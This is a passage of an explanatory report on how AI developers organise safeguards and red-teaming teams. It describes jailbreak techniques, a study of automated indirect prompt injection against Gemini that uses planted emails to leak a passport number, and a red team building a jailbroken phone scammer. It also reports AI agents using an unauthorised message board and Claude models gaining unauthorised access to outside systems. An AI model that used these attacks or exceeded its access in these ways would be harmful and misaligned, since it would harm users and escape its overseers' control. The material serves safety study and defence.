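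The Next Web cites critics of the merger who argue that a safety team inside research is less independent and has less leverage to delay or block a product. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a newsletter commentary on Heidecke's departure, argues that the new structure matters more than the number of leaders who have left. The safety teams report to Glaese, who reports to Chen, so an executive who wants better models sooner also supervises the people who may need to ask for more time. The Next Web also argued in August that a separate, named team is easier for regulators and journalists to hold responsible if a dangerous model is released.

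Both arguments can be right, because they apply to different jobs. People who design safer training benefit from being close to research, but people who decide whether the result is safe enough to release must be able to disappoint the researchers, which is harder if they share a boss. OpenAI could integrate the first job with research and keep the second separate, but the July merger put all the safety teams under Glaese.

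OpenAI's history also gives little reason to think a separate team is enough. Superalignment was co-led by the chief scientist and publicly promised computing power, but it reportedly didn't receive that power. The older structure also failed to prevent the Hugging Face attack. In late May, more than a month before the merger, one internal team noticed agents using an unauthorised message board, but the leaders who dealt with a related security incident in July did not know how serious the problem was. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules about when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond and who can stop a training run. Such rules could work under either reporting structure, provided managers follow them even when stopping a run is expensive.

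OpenAI releases products, looks for problems and then improves its protections. Robinson wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) notes that Robinson still described former colleagues as smart and hard-working. If Robinson is right, moving those colleagues to another department would not solve the problem. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

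The company has since brought in assessors who don't report to Chen. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would work inside the company to assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The arrangement includes procedures for resolving disputes and publishing findings. The assessors could restore some of the independence that critics think the merger took away, although they depend on OpenAI for access to the models.

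## How did Anthropic build its Frontier Red Team and its Safeguards organisation?

Anthropic's two main groups for this work began separately, the Frontier Red Team from tests for national security risks and Safeguards from trust and safety, the everyday work of enforcing rules on users. In its 2023 reply to the British government, Anthropic listed Trust & Safety among six teams that researched AI risks and described red-teaming as the work of a specialist outside all six.

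### A biology project becomes a team

That specialist was Logan Graham. In a curriculum vitae for the US Congress, Graham (2025) lists himself as head of the Frontier Red Team from November 2022, four months after he left the British prime minister's office. He had spent two years there as a special adviser, writing the national AI strategy and overseeing the biosecurity strategy. His Oxford doctorate in machine learning was on causality and interpretability rather than attacks.

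The November 2022 date is a little misleading, because Graham probably had few people to lead at first. In July 2023 Anthropic still called its biology work a test project and was just starting to recruit.

Anthropic aimed to use the project to find a method it could repeat in other subjects. Biosecurity experts first worked out which information would be dangerous, how someone would have to combine it and how accurate it would need to be. They then learned to get as much as they could out of the model, including by jailbreaking it. Anthropic wanted to turn their knowledge into automated tests that it could rerun on later models.

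The model sometimes gave accurate, detailed answers at an expert's level. Such answers were infrequent in most but not all areas of biology, and larger models seemed more capable. Anthropic judged that the help to an attacker was probably small but growing fairly fast. It briefed governments and other AI companies but kept the details secret, so the public could not check how serious the findings were. It also wanted to run a repeated experiment measuring how much a model sped up harmful work compared with a search engine.

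### Between research and policy

Heaton (2025), a member of the Frontier Red Team, described it in *Come and work with me on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team* as "embedded inside both Anthropic's policy and research organizations". Its members did technical experiments, but in 2025 they belonged to the policy division under Jack Clark, an Anthropic cofounder. Anthropic's other safety and security teams, including Safeguards, reported to its technical leaders, according to *Inside the Anthropic ‘Red Team’ tasked with breaking its AI models* (Goldman, 2025). The equivalent teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind were also closer to research and security.

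Graham told Goldman that his team protects society from Anthropic's own models, whereas an ordinary security red team protects an organisation from outside attackers. People outside the company therefore need to know the team's results, and Anthropic explicitly gave it the job of publicising them. The team started a blog in August 2025. That month Keane Lucas, a researcher on the team and former US Air Force captain, told a hackers' convention that Claude had beaten many human competitors in hacking contests. He also described Claude's failures, such as making up the secret codes it was supposed to steal.

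Heaton describes small sub-teams for biosecurity, cybersecurity and autonomy (what a model can do by itself). They work out how a model could cause a catastrophe, test for the skills it would need, predict when those skills might emerge and build safe demonstrations for experts and officials. In one autonomy experiment, Anthropic let Claude run a small automated shop in its office for about a month.

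Other members run the tests for Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. They build isolated computer systems where a model can safely attempt attacks, and write software that helps it perform at its best. If a poor test made a dangerous model look weak, Anthropic might release it with too little protection. Although the team is in the policy division, Goldman credits its assessments with leading Anthropic to apply ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4.

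The Frontier Red Team had about 15 researchers in 2025, including three physicists and a bioengineering expert. Graham said the quality he most wanted was "craftiness". For 2026, Anthropic advertised a post on the team to study highly autonomous, self-improving AI systems, especially ones that can control physical equipment.

### The March 2025 report

Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) covers a year of tests on four model releases. The team saw early signs of rapid progress in hacking and biology but judged that the models did not yet substantially increase risks to national security.

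Many of the hacking tests were capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a player breaks into deliberately flawed software to retrieve a secret code. In less than a year, Claude went from solving under a quarter of the puzzles in a set written for high-school competitions to nearly all of them. On Cybench, a harder set, the share it solved within five attempts rose from about 5% to about a third. The team also wrote new puzzles to make sure that Claude hadn't memorised published solutions.

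Because these puzzles leave out much of a real attack, the team and experts at Carnegie Mellon University also tested models on simulated networks of about 50 computers. A model had to explore the network, break into one machine and move from there to others. No model could do this alone, but when researchers gave them a set of hacking tools called Incalmo, Claude and other models followed simple instructions and carried out an attack similar to a known theft of personal data from a credit reporting agency. Anthropic expected later models to need less of this help.

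In biology, Claude went within a year from scoring below leading virologists to scoring comfortably above them on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, though it was still worse than experts at interpreting scientific figures. The team also ran small versions of the comparison Anthropic had proposed in 2023. Participants planned on paper how to obtain a biological weapon, some with Claude and others with only the internet. Those with Claude seemed to do better, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

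These trials are weak evidence about real attacks because they were small, some participants were Anthropic employees, and they tested written plans rather than laboratory work. But they gave Anthropic useful warning. The company wrote in March that its models were getting closer to needing ASL-3 protections, and it activated those protections in May.

The US government did the nuclear weapons testing itself because the information is so sensitive. The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Department of Energy, tested Claude in a classified environment. Goldman reports that the agency and Anthropic later developed a tool to flag potentially dangerous conversations about nuclear technology.

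### Does the red team serve Anthropic's policy influence?

This work can also help Anthropic in Washington. Jen Weedon, who researches AI red-teaming at Columbia University, told Goldman that placing the team under its policy division "likely gives Anthropic leverage" there and shows how talk of safety also serves as strategy. Wendy Anderson, a former Defense Department staffer, said that companies known for safety help shape the rules, which determine who gets the most valuable work. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, has accused Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of scaring lawmakers into rules that would hurt Anthropic's rivals. Amodei called this "an outrageous lie".

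Leicht argues in *Anthropic Against Itself* that the company's roles increasingly conflict, because it develops AI, informs the public about AI and campaigns over AI policy. Its support for California's Senate Bill 53 was one of three events in 2025 that gave some people the impression that it had an agenda. Officials may dismiss a true warning from the red team as part of a campaign.

Clark told Goldman that putting the team under policy was a "very intentional decision". The team was meant to give everyone better information about the risks and encourage others to work on them. Clark expected this to eventually create a much larger market for AI, but said the main purpose was to learn about safety. Anthropic also wrote in the March 2025 report that the testing "helps us move faster, not slower" because it could plan its tests and safeguards in advance.

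Outsiders can't easily tell which motive matters more, but the motive matters less when other people can check the findings. The American and British governments' testing institutes examined Claude 3.7 Sonnet before its release. However, Clark especially trusted some hacking tests because Anthropic had never published them, so models could not have learned the answers. That is a good reason to keep the tests secret, but secrecy also prevents outsiders from repeating them.

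The team has published findings that embarrass Anthropic. In July 2026 it disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems, though Anthropic began looking for such incidents only after OpenAI reported one.

In March 2026, Anthropic partly separated research from lobbying by moving its Frontier Red Team and its researchers on economics and social effects into a new Anthropic Institute. Clark leads the Institute, while Sarah Heck leads a separate Public Policy team that argues for the company's positions on matters such as export controls. This partly answers Weedon and Leicht, although both groups still work for a company with an interest in what the researchers find.

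If Anthropic hoped the red team would win it goodwill from the government, the results have been poor. Fortune (2026) reported that US export controls forced the company to disable its Mythos model for two weeks in June 2026. Revell (2026) reported in *Anthropic calls for industry-wide AI safety standards* that Graham publicly called for such standards in July. They would appeal to someone worried about AI that hacks and tries to improve itself, but also to a company that expected to meet them more easily than its rivals.

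### From trust and safety to Safeguards

Leaders of Safeguards came from internet and finance companies that had long dealt with fraud and abuse. Vinay Rao, an earlier head of Safeguards, led the development of Anthropic's systems for detecting misuse and enforcing its rules, according to Tech Policy Press. He had worked on safety at YouTube, Airbnb and the payments company Stripe. Jacob Klein, the head of threat intelligence, had built the trust and safety organisation at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, according to RSA Conference.

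Much of Safeguards' work would be familiar at any large website. During the 2024 US election, Anthropic examined when Claude might give outdated information and added a banner that sent users to a reliable source on voting. Before launching a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, the company found that the tool could help people produce and send spam. Staff then built new ways to detect such use and an option to switch the tool off for suspicious accounts. Safeguards also works with ThroughLine, which specialises in online crisis support, so that Claude doesn't just refuse to talk to someone who mentions self-harm.

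Dave Orr became head of Safeguards in 2025, after Anthropic activated ASL-3. He was previously director of engineering for AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind (Stanford Law School, *David Orr*). In a recruitment post, *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, Orr wrote that Safeguards built classifiers and probes that checked every turn of every conversation with Opus. A probe monitors the model's internal activity for signs of dangerous content.

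Orr described this as a hard machine learning problem. A company testing its own software and a criminal might use identical wording to ask Claude to find a flaw in a program. Safeguards therefore had to consider the request, Claude's reply and information about the account together. Orr wanted to hire machine learning experts, with or without safety experience, for an organisation that had relied heavily on enforcement specialists.

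One reader replied that most of these people could do more good by preventing misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. The reader expected misuse through a company's own service to be easier to solve. Attackers could also use stolen models or freely downloadable ones, which the reader estimated were 6 to 12 months behind the best, and Anthropic's classifiers would not stop them. In 2023, Anthropic had raised a similar concern about downloadable models.

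Orr agreed that alignment was extremely important, but argued that good safeguards at Anthropic put pressure on other companies to improve theirs. He said Anthropic's actions had influenced him while he was at Google DeepMind. This is useful first-hand evidence, even though he had just changed employers. But it doesn't answer the point about downloadable models, because pressure on rival companies helps only if it also affects the developers of those models.

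Anthropic calls this strategy a "race to the top". Some safety researchers think the race itself is the problem. Steven Adler, formerly of OpenAI, said that many researchers Adler knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to "get everyone killed" (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*).

### The Safeguards Research Team

Anthropic announced a safeguards research team in 2025, after publishing its research on Constitutional Classifiers. Mrinank Sharma led the team, and Anthropic named nine other members: Scott Goodfriend, Erik Jones, Taesung Lee, Euan Ong, Alwin Peng, Ted Sumers, Meg Tong, Jerry Wei and Giulio Zhou.

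The team planned to study jailbreaks, automated red-teaming, and ways of monitoring models for both misuse and misalignment. The attacks it worked on included many-shot jailbreaking, which fills a prompt with invented examples of a chatbot answering harmful questions so that the real chatbot continues the pattern, and best-of-N jailbreaking, which tries many random variations of a request until one gets through. The team also worked on responding quickly to new attacks.

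The researchers rely on the engineers who run the deployed defences to report problems that laboratory tests might miss. For example, if a new classifier caught more attacks but also blocked many biology students, the engineers would see this in real traffic. In return, the researchers help decide which threats the wider organisation should prepare for. They also take on projects through the Anthropic Fellows Program and MATS, which train people new to safety research.

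Sharma resigned on 9 February 2026, as NDTV reported. NE Herald's *'World in peril'* (2026) quotes a letter to colleagues in which he warned of "a whole series of interconnected crises", of which AI was only one. South First points out that the letter describes pressure and drifting values but makes no concrete allegation about Anthropic, though many commentators suspected that the company had compromised on safety. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left that September, directly accused Anthropic of acting recklessly by continuing to develop advanced AI.

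Sharma's departure is therefore weak evidence about the quality of the safeguards, and Anthropic continued the research. Ten days after he left, the company set itself the goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. It had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed by January 2027, but it reached the goal in October 2026.

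### From red-teamers to nuclear analysts

In 2023 Anthropic was looking for technical researchers who could build prototypes quickly. Its later advertisements cover a much wider range of work.

| Date | Job | Main work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 2025 | Research engineers and scientists, Frontier Red Team | Testing models' skills in biology, hacking and autonomy |
| 2025 | Staff Red Team Specialist, Safeguards | Attacking Anthropic's products as a criminal would |
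| 2025 | Safeguards Analyst, User Well-being | Enforcing rules, at first on child safety |
| March 2026 | Policy Manager, Chemical Weapons and High-Yield Explosives | Helping to train Claude not to assist with such weapons |
| July 2026 | Enforcement Analyst, Radiological & Nuclear Harms | Preventing misuse of Claude for nuclear or radiological harm |

The Frontier Red Team studies what Claude could do for an attacker, while Anthropic's *Staff Red Team Specialist, Safeguards* role involves attacking the accounts, payments and product features around Claude. For example, a fraudster might open hundreds of accounts with stolen cards and split a forbidden project among them. The specialist tries such combinations before criminals do. The role pays $275,000 to $355,000 a year.

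Anthropic wanted someone with experience breaking into software, and listed adversarial machine learning only as a possible advantage. It was recruiting leading robustness researchers such as Nicholas Carlini in the same year, but much of the work of protecting a product is ordinary security work. Anthropic's *Safeguards Analyst, User Well-being* role is even further from academic adversarial machine learning, since the analyst builds and carries out enforcement procedures.

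The weapons jobs require expertise that few AI researchers have. Semafor's *Anthropic hires explosives expert to prevent misuse* (2026) reported on the policy manager's post. According to The Jerusalem Post, applicants needed at least five years' experience in defence against chemical weapons or explosives, as well as knowledge of dirty bombs. The salary was $245,000 to $285,000. Someone with this background can tell whether an answer about explosives only repeats a school textbook or gives a bomb-maker a missing step.

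By July 2026, Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) counted 32 openings for people to prevent misuse, in subjects from financial scams to nuclear weapons. A spokesperson told Axios that Anthropic regularly hires experts in sensitive fields to test its systems and strengthen its defences before a model's release. The job titles specify the harm to attract the right candidates. In November, *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that Anthropic also planned to reassign more than 100 additional engineers to safety.

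## What did Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, xAI and Chinese developers build?

Safeguards and red-teaming teams grew unevenly at other developers. Google and Microsoft already employed people to attack their own software, and they extended this work to AI. Meta moved from giving away safety tools to running a team that tests its models before release. xAI had only a few safety staff and appears to have lost most of them. Three leading Chinese developers have disclosed little about their safety staff.

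### Google's overlapping teams

In April 2023 Google merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, into Google DeepMind. This put robustness researchers from Brain, such as Nicholas Carlini, in the same organisation as the people building Gemini.

Google's AI Red Team is separate from Google DeepMind and tests AI systems across the company. *Why Red Teams Play a Central Role in Helping Organizations Secure AI* (Fabian and Crisp, 2023) lists six kinds of attack that such a team should try. Several, such as adversarial examples and poisoned training data, come from academic research, while others, such as stealing the model, are closer to ordinary security work.

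According to Security Boulevard's *Google Launches Red Team to Secure AI Systems Against Attacks* (2023), Daniel Fabian, the head of all Google's red teams, said the AI red team drew on Google's investigators of real hackers, its Trust & Safety staff and Google DeepMind's research on new attacks. Google later said it relies so much on red-teaming for AI because real attacks on AI have been rare, so it has to invent realistic ones, while other kinds of security benefit from long records of past breaches.

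In 2023 Google Research described its BRAIDS team, which builds tools that help product teams find ethical and safety risks. Google DeepMind also has staff who work on its safety framework and on AGI safety. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts grade AI companies for the non-profit Future of Life Institute, summarises an April 2025 report by the AGI safety researchers. They planned to concentrate on misuse and misaligned systems. To defend against misalignment, they proposed training the model well and surrounding it with security measures in case the training fails.

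The index counts 40 Google DeepMind publications on extreme risks from 2023 to May 2026, compared with 46 from Anthropic and 28 from OpenAI. This makes Google DeepMind one of the three main corporate publishers of this research, but the published survey answers don't mention any of its safety teams by name.

### Attacking Gemini automatically

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind continuously attacks past, current and future versions of Gemini. The paper treats prompt injection as a security problem that ordinary tests for offensive or harmful answers would miss.

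In one test, a user mentions a passport number in a conversation with Gemini and later asks it to summarise the latest email. An attacker wrote that email to get Gemini to send them the number. The attacker doesn't know anything the user has said, so the same message has to work on many people.

The researchers created 2,000 artificial conversations for each scenario, developed attacks on some of them and kept others for the final test. An attack succeeds only if Gemini uses its email or calendar tool to pass on the correct information. A computer can check this, so nobody has to judge whether an answer is harmful, which Rando and colleagues found to be one of the difficulties in jailbreak research.

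Staff found the first successful attacks by hand but couldn't keep up with changes to Gemini, so they built automated attackers. These write a message, measure how close Gemini comes to obeying it, and revise it. In every scenario, at least one of the three main methods succeeded against an undefended Gemini 2.0 in over 70% of test conversations. Producing a highly successful attack cost less than $10.

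The team then tried eight defences, such as a separate model that looks for signs of an attack. It tested each defence first with attacks developed against the undefended model, then with attacks adapted to that defence. The adapted attacks did at least as well as the original ones in 16 of the 24 combinations of defence and attack method. Shi and colleagues suspect that, in the other eight, some defences disrupted the attackers' search without making Gemini robust. Many of the failed defences for image classifiers had the same flaw.

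Google DeepMind also trained Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks, pairing each with a response that does what the user asked and ignores the attacker. The training included the email tool but not the calendar tool, so the calendar results show whether what the model learned carried over to an unfamiliar task.

| Tool | How the attacker searched | Success against Gemini 2.0 | Success against Gemini 2.5 |
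| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Email | Exploring many wordings and dropping weak ones | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | One model writes, another criticises | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Adding random text | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | Exploring many wordings and dropping weak ones | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | One model writes, another criticises | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Adding random text | 98.6% | 0% |

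The attack success rate fell by about 47 percentage points on average, but the best attack on the calendar still nearly always worked. In a simpler test, which used attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, the rate fell from 92% to 18%. The researchers write that they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness if they had run only this test.

Adding a written warning not to reveal private information reduced the 94.6% rate to 6.2%. With the same warning, the rate for Gemini 2.0 had been 10.8%, so most of the protection in this scenario came from the warning rather than the training. However, the warning could also stop Gemini from sending a passport number to a travel agent when the user wants it sent.

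These figures don't measure how often attacks succeed against the public version of Gemini, which has further protections around the model. The researchers think attacks in ordinary language remained effective partly because Gemini 2.5 was more capable than its predecessor. A model that follows instructions better may also follow an attacker's instructions better, so each new model needs new tests.

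### Microsoft's central red team

Microsoft founded its AI Red Team in 2018, when its main task was finding ordinary security flaws and ways to fool older machine learning systems. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products between 2021 and October 2024. Microsoft was adding AI to its products too quickly for manual testing, so the team built PyRIT, a free program that generates attacks, runs them and scores the results.

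Microsoft's red team only finds problems, and the product teams have to fix them. Other groups at the company run standard safety benchmarks, which compare models on a fixed set of questions. Benchmarks can only measure harms that somebody has already thought of, so the red team looks for new ones. In one operation, it connected a jailbroken model to speech software to build an automated telephone scammer.

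Bullwinkel and colleagues found that basic methods often worked as well as attacks calculated from a model's internals, and sometimes better. This is one of the paper's eight lessons, and it is awkward for academic adversarial machine learning. One model that usually refused illegal requests in text often complied when the same kind of request appeared in a picture. Real attackers also prefer simple methods.

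The team therefore recommends starting with the harm that a product could cause and working backwards to the attack. People might use the same model to write stories or to summarise patients' medical records, where a mistake could do much more damage. The weakness may also be outside the model. One video application used an outdated component that would have let an attacker reach Microsoft's internal systems with a specially made file, and testing only the model would not have revealed it.

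Several of the lessons are about the limits of automation. A language model can recognise hate speech fairly reliably, but the team needed human experts to judge answers about medicine, hacking and weapons. People also have to judge whether a chatbot has responded well to someone who is grieving or considering self-harm. Some harms appear only over many attempts, so to look for gender bias in an image generator, the team requested 50 pictures for each description, such as a secretary talking to a boss, and labelled the people in them by hand.

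Bullwinkel and colleagues expect that the work of securing AI systems will never be finished. They aim to make attacks cost more than they are worth, partly through repeated rounds of attack and repair, which Microsoft used on its Phi-3 models. This goal is realistic for fraud, where the attacker wants a profit, but less reassuring for biological weapons, since a terrorist may be willing to spend far more than the attack could earn.

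The number of operations shows how active the team was, but it is weak evidence of how much safer the products became. The paper gives examples of repairs but doesn't report how many of the team's findings the product teams fixed.

### Meta's move from open tools to preparedness

Meta founded an AI red team in 2019, according to *From Google To Nvidia, Tech Giants Have Hired Hackers To Break AI* (2023). The team organised contests in which hackers tried to get hate speech, nudity and faked images past the filters on Facebook and Instagram. Filtering users' posts is a different job from stopping a language model from helping someone make a weapon.

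In 2023 Meta offered its Llama language models as free downloads. It couldn't run safeguards on the downloaded copies, so it released safety tools for users to run themselves, such as Llama Guard, a classifier it published that December. Businesses could add Llama Guard to their chatbots, but it was optional, so anyone who wanted to use a model for crime could leave it out.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in 2024 that open models were safer because more people could examine them. In July 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark in its Meta AI service, where it could control the safeguards.

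When asked about its safety teams for the 2026 index, Meta named an AI Security Team and a Preparedness & Red Teaming & Alignment Team, which is part of Meta Superintelligence Labs. The two teams wrote Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026). When Meta announced this series of reports, it promised to explain its decisions to release models and admit where its tests had fallen short. According to the University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model*, Meta also tested Muse Spark with PropensityBench, which researchers at the university and Scale AI had developed.

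The teams' next report, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026), had a more serious result. It put the model in the "high risk" category before safeguards, though not for loss of control. Meta then added several layers of protection, concluded that the remaining risk was "moderate or lower" and released the model. The same two teams reported the risk and argued that Meta had contained it. The Future of Life Institute found no provision for an internal or external audit in Meta's framework.

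Even so, Meta now publishes much more about the dangers of its models than it did in 2023, and it rose from sixth to fourth place in the index. It had used red-teamers for years, including 350 it hired in July 2023, so the main changes were in what they tested and how much Meta published.

### xAI's disappearing safety team

In July 2025 xAI told the Future of Life Institute that three engineers worked on AI safety, covering long-term research and practical work on jailbreaks and classifiers. One more person worked on product safety. xAI published a risk management framework that August but didn't identify in it who would decide whether to release a model.

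Jimmy Ba, an xAI cofounder who led research and safety, left in February 2026, by which time half of the company's 12 founders had gone, according to Fortune (2026). Two former employees criticised xAI anonymously in The Verge. According to *What’s behind the mass exodus at xAI?*, one said that "safety is a dead org at xAI" and that the company had let the safety team go, leaving little review of its models. The other said that Elon Musk regarded safety measures as censorship, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*.

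MEXC's *Everyone’s job is safety* (2026) quotes Musk as responding that safety is everyone's job. Engineers throughout a company can make its products safer, but building a classifier or testing whether a model will help with weapons takes months of specialised work, and people with other jobs may never find time for it.

Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) describes a lawsuit by Devin Kim, an engineer who says xAI dismissed him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety concerns to its leaders.

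The experts who graded companies for the 2026 index found no evidence of "a meaningful safety team" at xAI, which fell from fourth to seventh place. They may have found none partly because xAI didn't answer that year's survey. But they also pointed out that xAI had published no results on whether its models could automate AI research, and that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexual images of real people, including children.

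None of this evidence is conclusive on its own, and xAI has not confirmed that it closed a safety team. But the former employees' accounts fit what the reviewers found, and a team of four could have disappeared after a few departures.

The company may have rebuilt some of this work since the index stopped collecting evidence in June. SpaceX, which now develops Grok, released a new version in September. *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) describes some of the changes as safety upgrades. SpaceX has also promised to form the internal team described in the White House accord.

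### What Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek disclose

In 2025, Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, told the Future of Life Institute that information about its safety teams was confidential. A year later it named a Safety Center with at least ten technical staff, who work on jailbreak prevention, classifiers and controls for its online service. It also reported rehearsing its response to an AI emergency in the past year, which it had not claimed in 2025.

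In 2025 the company said it had published and was implementing a safety framework, but in 2026 it said it had not yet published one. This inconsistency is a good reason to be cautious about its other answers, most of which outsiders can't check.

Alibaba didn't answer the survey. The Future of Life Institute credits it with two layers of safety work, one by the team that builds its Qwen models and another by the company's security team. The index counts four Alibaba papers as safety research and none from Z.ai or DeepSeek.

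DeepSeek discloses the least. It has no public safety framework, didn't answer the survey, and has published nothing that the index could use to describe a safety team, though it may have one. All three companies have signed a set of Chinese voluntary commitments, which include appointing a leader for AI safety and creating specialised teams. The French developer Mistral also has no published framework and finished below all three, so this lack of disclosure is not unique to China.

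The three Chinese companies also let people download many of their models. As with Llama, the developers' safeguards don't cover those copies, but outside researchers can examine them in ways that OpenAI and Anthropic rarely allow. DeepSeek even releases versions saved partway through training, so academics can study the models' robustness without the company's help.

### Where should the attackers sit?

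Microsoft's central red team sees many products, so when a trick works on one, the team can test it on others. Its members also don't have to defend their own designs. But they depend on busy product teams to act on what they find. This arrangement suits a company that puts AI into many products and builds many of them on another developer's models, which it may not be able to retrain.

Google DeepMind's Gemini testers are much closer to the people who train the model, and can turn a successful attack into training material for the next version. Such a team may train a model to pass the team's own tests. To guard against this, Google DeepMind left the calendar tool out of training and let its attackers adapt. Both precautions exposed weaknesses that the easier tests had missed.

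A security department that takes on AI, as Google's did, knows from experience how criminals and foreign governments operate. It is also likely to notice stolen passwords and outdated software that a machine learning researcher might overlook. But it has no particular advantage in judging whether a model's answer would help someone grow a dangerous virus, because the model may be working as designed.

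Google uses all three approaches, which makes it less likely that a whole class of problem goes unnoticed but can make responsibility unclear. Under Google DeepMind's safety framework, an "appropriate governance function" must accept the remaining risk before a release, but the Future of Life Institute could not tell which body that was.

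## How many people do this work?

In March 2026 about 373 people worked full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, according to a newspaper columnist's rough estimate. That is about 3.4% of the four companies' staff. The estimate doesn't show how many of those people build safeguards or red-team models. Other counts put OpenAI's safety staff at either 15 or 200, depending on how they define safety work.

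### What the companies told a survey

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies about teams "focused primarily on technical AI safety research". Its examples of such research included testing for dangerous capabilities and studying what happens inside a model. It asked for each team's name, mission and approximate number of full-time equivalent (FTE) technical staff. It also asked companies to distinguish immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks, from longer-term research.

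One FTE normally means one person's full working week, so two half-time employees count as one. The survey added a rule that each person should count only once, in their main team. If an engineer on a fine-tuning team spends one day a week training a chatbot to refuse questions about explosives, that work is a fifth of an FTE, but the survey's rule leaves the engineer out of the count.

The question also covered only researchers and research engineers, so a company that answered it as written would leave out the analysts who ban abusive accounts and most of the people who write usage policies.

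xAI gave the Future of Life Institute exact numbers, for a total of four people, while Z.ai gave none until the following year. OpenAI wrote that it had multiple teams working on safety, alignment, evaluations, trustworthiness and governance, but gave no numbers. Anthropic's answer, in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025), named alignment science, interpretability, the Frontier Red Team and Safeguards "and more", also without numbers.

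The institute allowed companies to skip questions and told them it planned to publish their answers. Companies may have had good reasons to withhold the figures, since rivals could use them and many employees are hard to classify. But Anthropic did count its security staff in 2025, when its own policy called for it.

The institute kept the same questions for its next edition so readers could compare companies over time. If the large developers answered with numbers, their answers would measure growth much better than the scattered counts that exist now.

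### Counts from testimony and news reports

The best figure for OpenAI comes from a courtroom. Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor and member of OpenAI's board, testified in May 2026 in the court battle between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. Field (2026), in *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, reported the total for The Verge and listed the groups Kolter described:

- Safety Systems, which works on guardrails and evaluations
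- Preparedness
- an alignment team, which helps train models to act in line with human values
- a model policy team, which writes OpenAI's specification of how its models should behave
- other teams that focus on investigations

Kolter was in a good position to know, and he had reason to be careful because he was giving evidence in court. But 200 is a round number, and OpenAI had an interest in appearing responsible. Kolter also testified about OpenAI's closure of its Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams, and said other teams were doing some of their research. OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations two months later, so a new count might not cover the same groups.

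The public counts for Anthropic cover small teams. The Wall Street Journal put the Frontier Red Team at 11 people in December 2024, and Fortune put it at about 15 in September 2025. Anthropic named ten members of its Safeguards Research Team in 2025, which is only part of the Safeguards organisation.

### Estimates by outsiders

The estimate for all four companies comes from a March 2026 column by Bloomberg's Parmy Olson, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026). Olson called it a "rough estimate" and wrote that the people responsible for AI safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight. *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column, gives the figures as roughly 373 people out of more than 11,000, which works out to about 3.4%.

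Mentat points out that the column didn't define "safety" or explain how Olson counted. It also gives about 200 people for OpenAI and two or three for xAI, which would leave about 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together. The OpenAI figure matches Kolter's, but this only mildly supports the estimate because both figures may come from the same source.

Even if Olson missed as many people as the column counted, the share would still be small, rising from 3.4% to less than 7%.

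*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the whole field, including universities, non-profit organisations and government institutes, has about 600 FTEs in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. Only about 14% of the technical total work at OpenAI (15 people), Anthropic (40) or Google DeepMind (30). The post counts 50 technical staff at the British government's AI Security Institute, more than at any of the three companies.

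The post's author looked at team web pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, then made "an intuitive guess" for each organisation. The author aimed to include teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability, and acknowledged that this could miss many employees who work on safety only some of the time. One reader was surprised by the low numbers for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and another thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people.

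A third reader noticed that the author's new figures for past years were consistently higher than the old ones, and suggested that the 2025 count might be 50–100% too low. The author called this a good observation but thought that adding more organisations and changing the growth model might explain part of the revision. Anthropic's figure does look low. Its Frontier Red Team and Safeguards Research Team together had about 25 people in 2025, which would leave only 15 people in the count for all its work on alignment and interpretability.

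| Group | Date | Count | Who the count includes | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | August 2024 | About 16 | Researchers on the safety of AGI | Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee |
| OpenAI | 2025 | 15 | Full-time technical safety researchers | *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* |
| OpenAI | May 2026 | About 200 | Safety, preparedness, alignment, model policy and investigations | Field |
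| Anthropic | 2025 | 40 | Full-time technical safety researchers | *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* |
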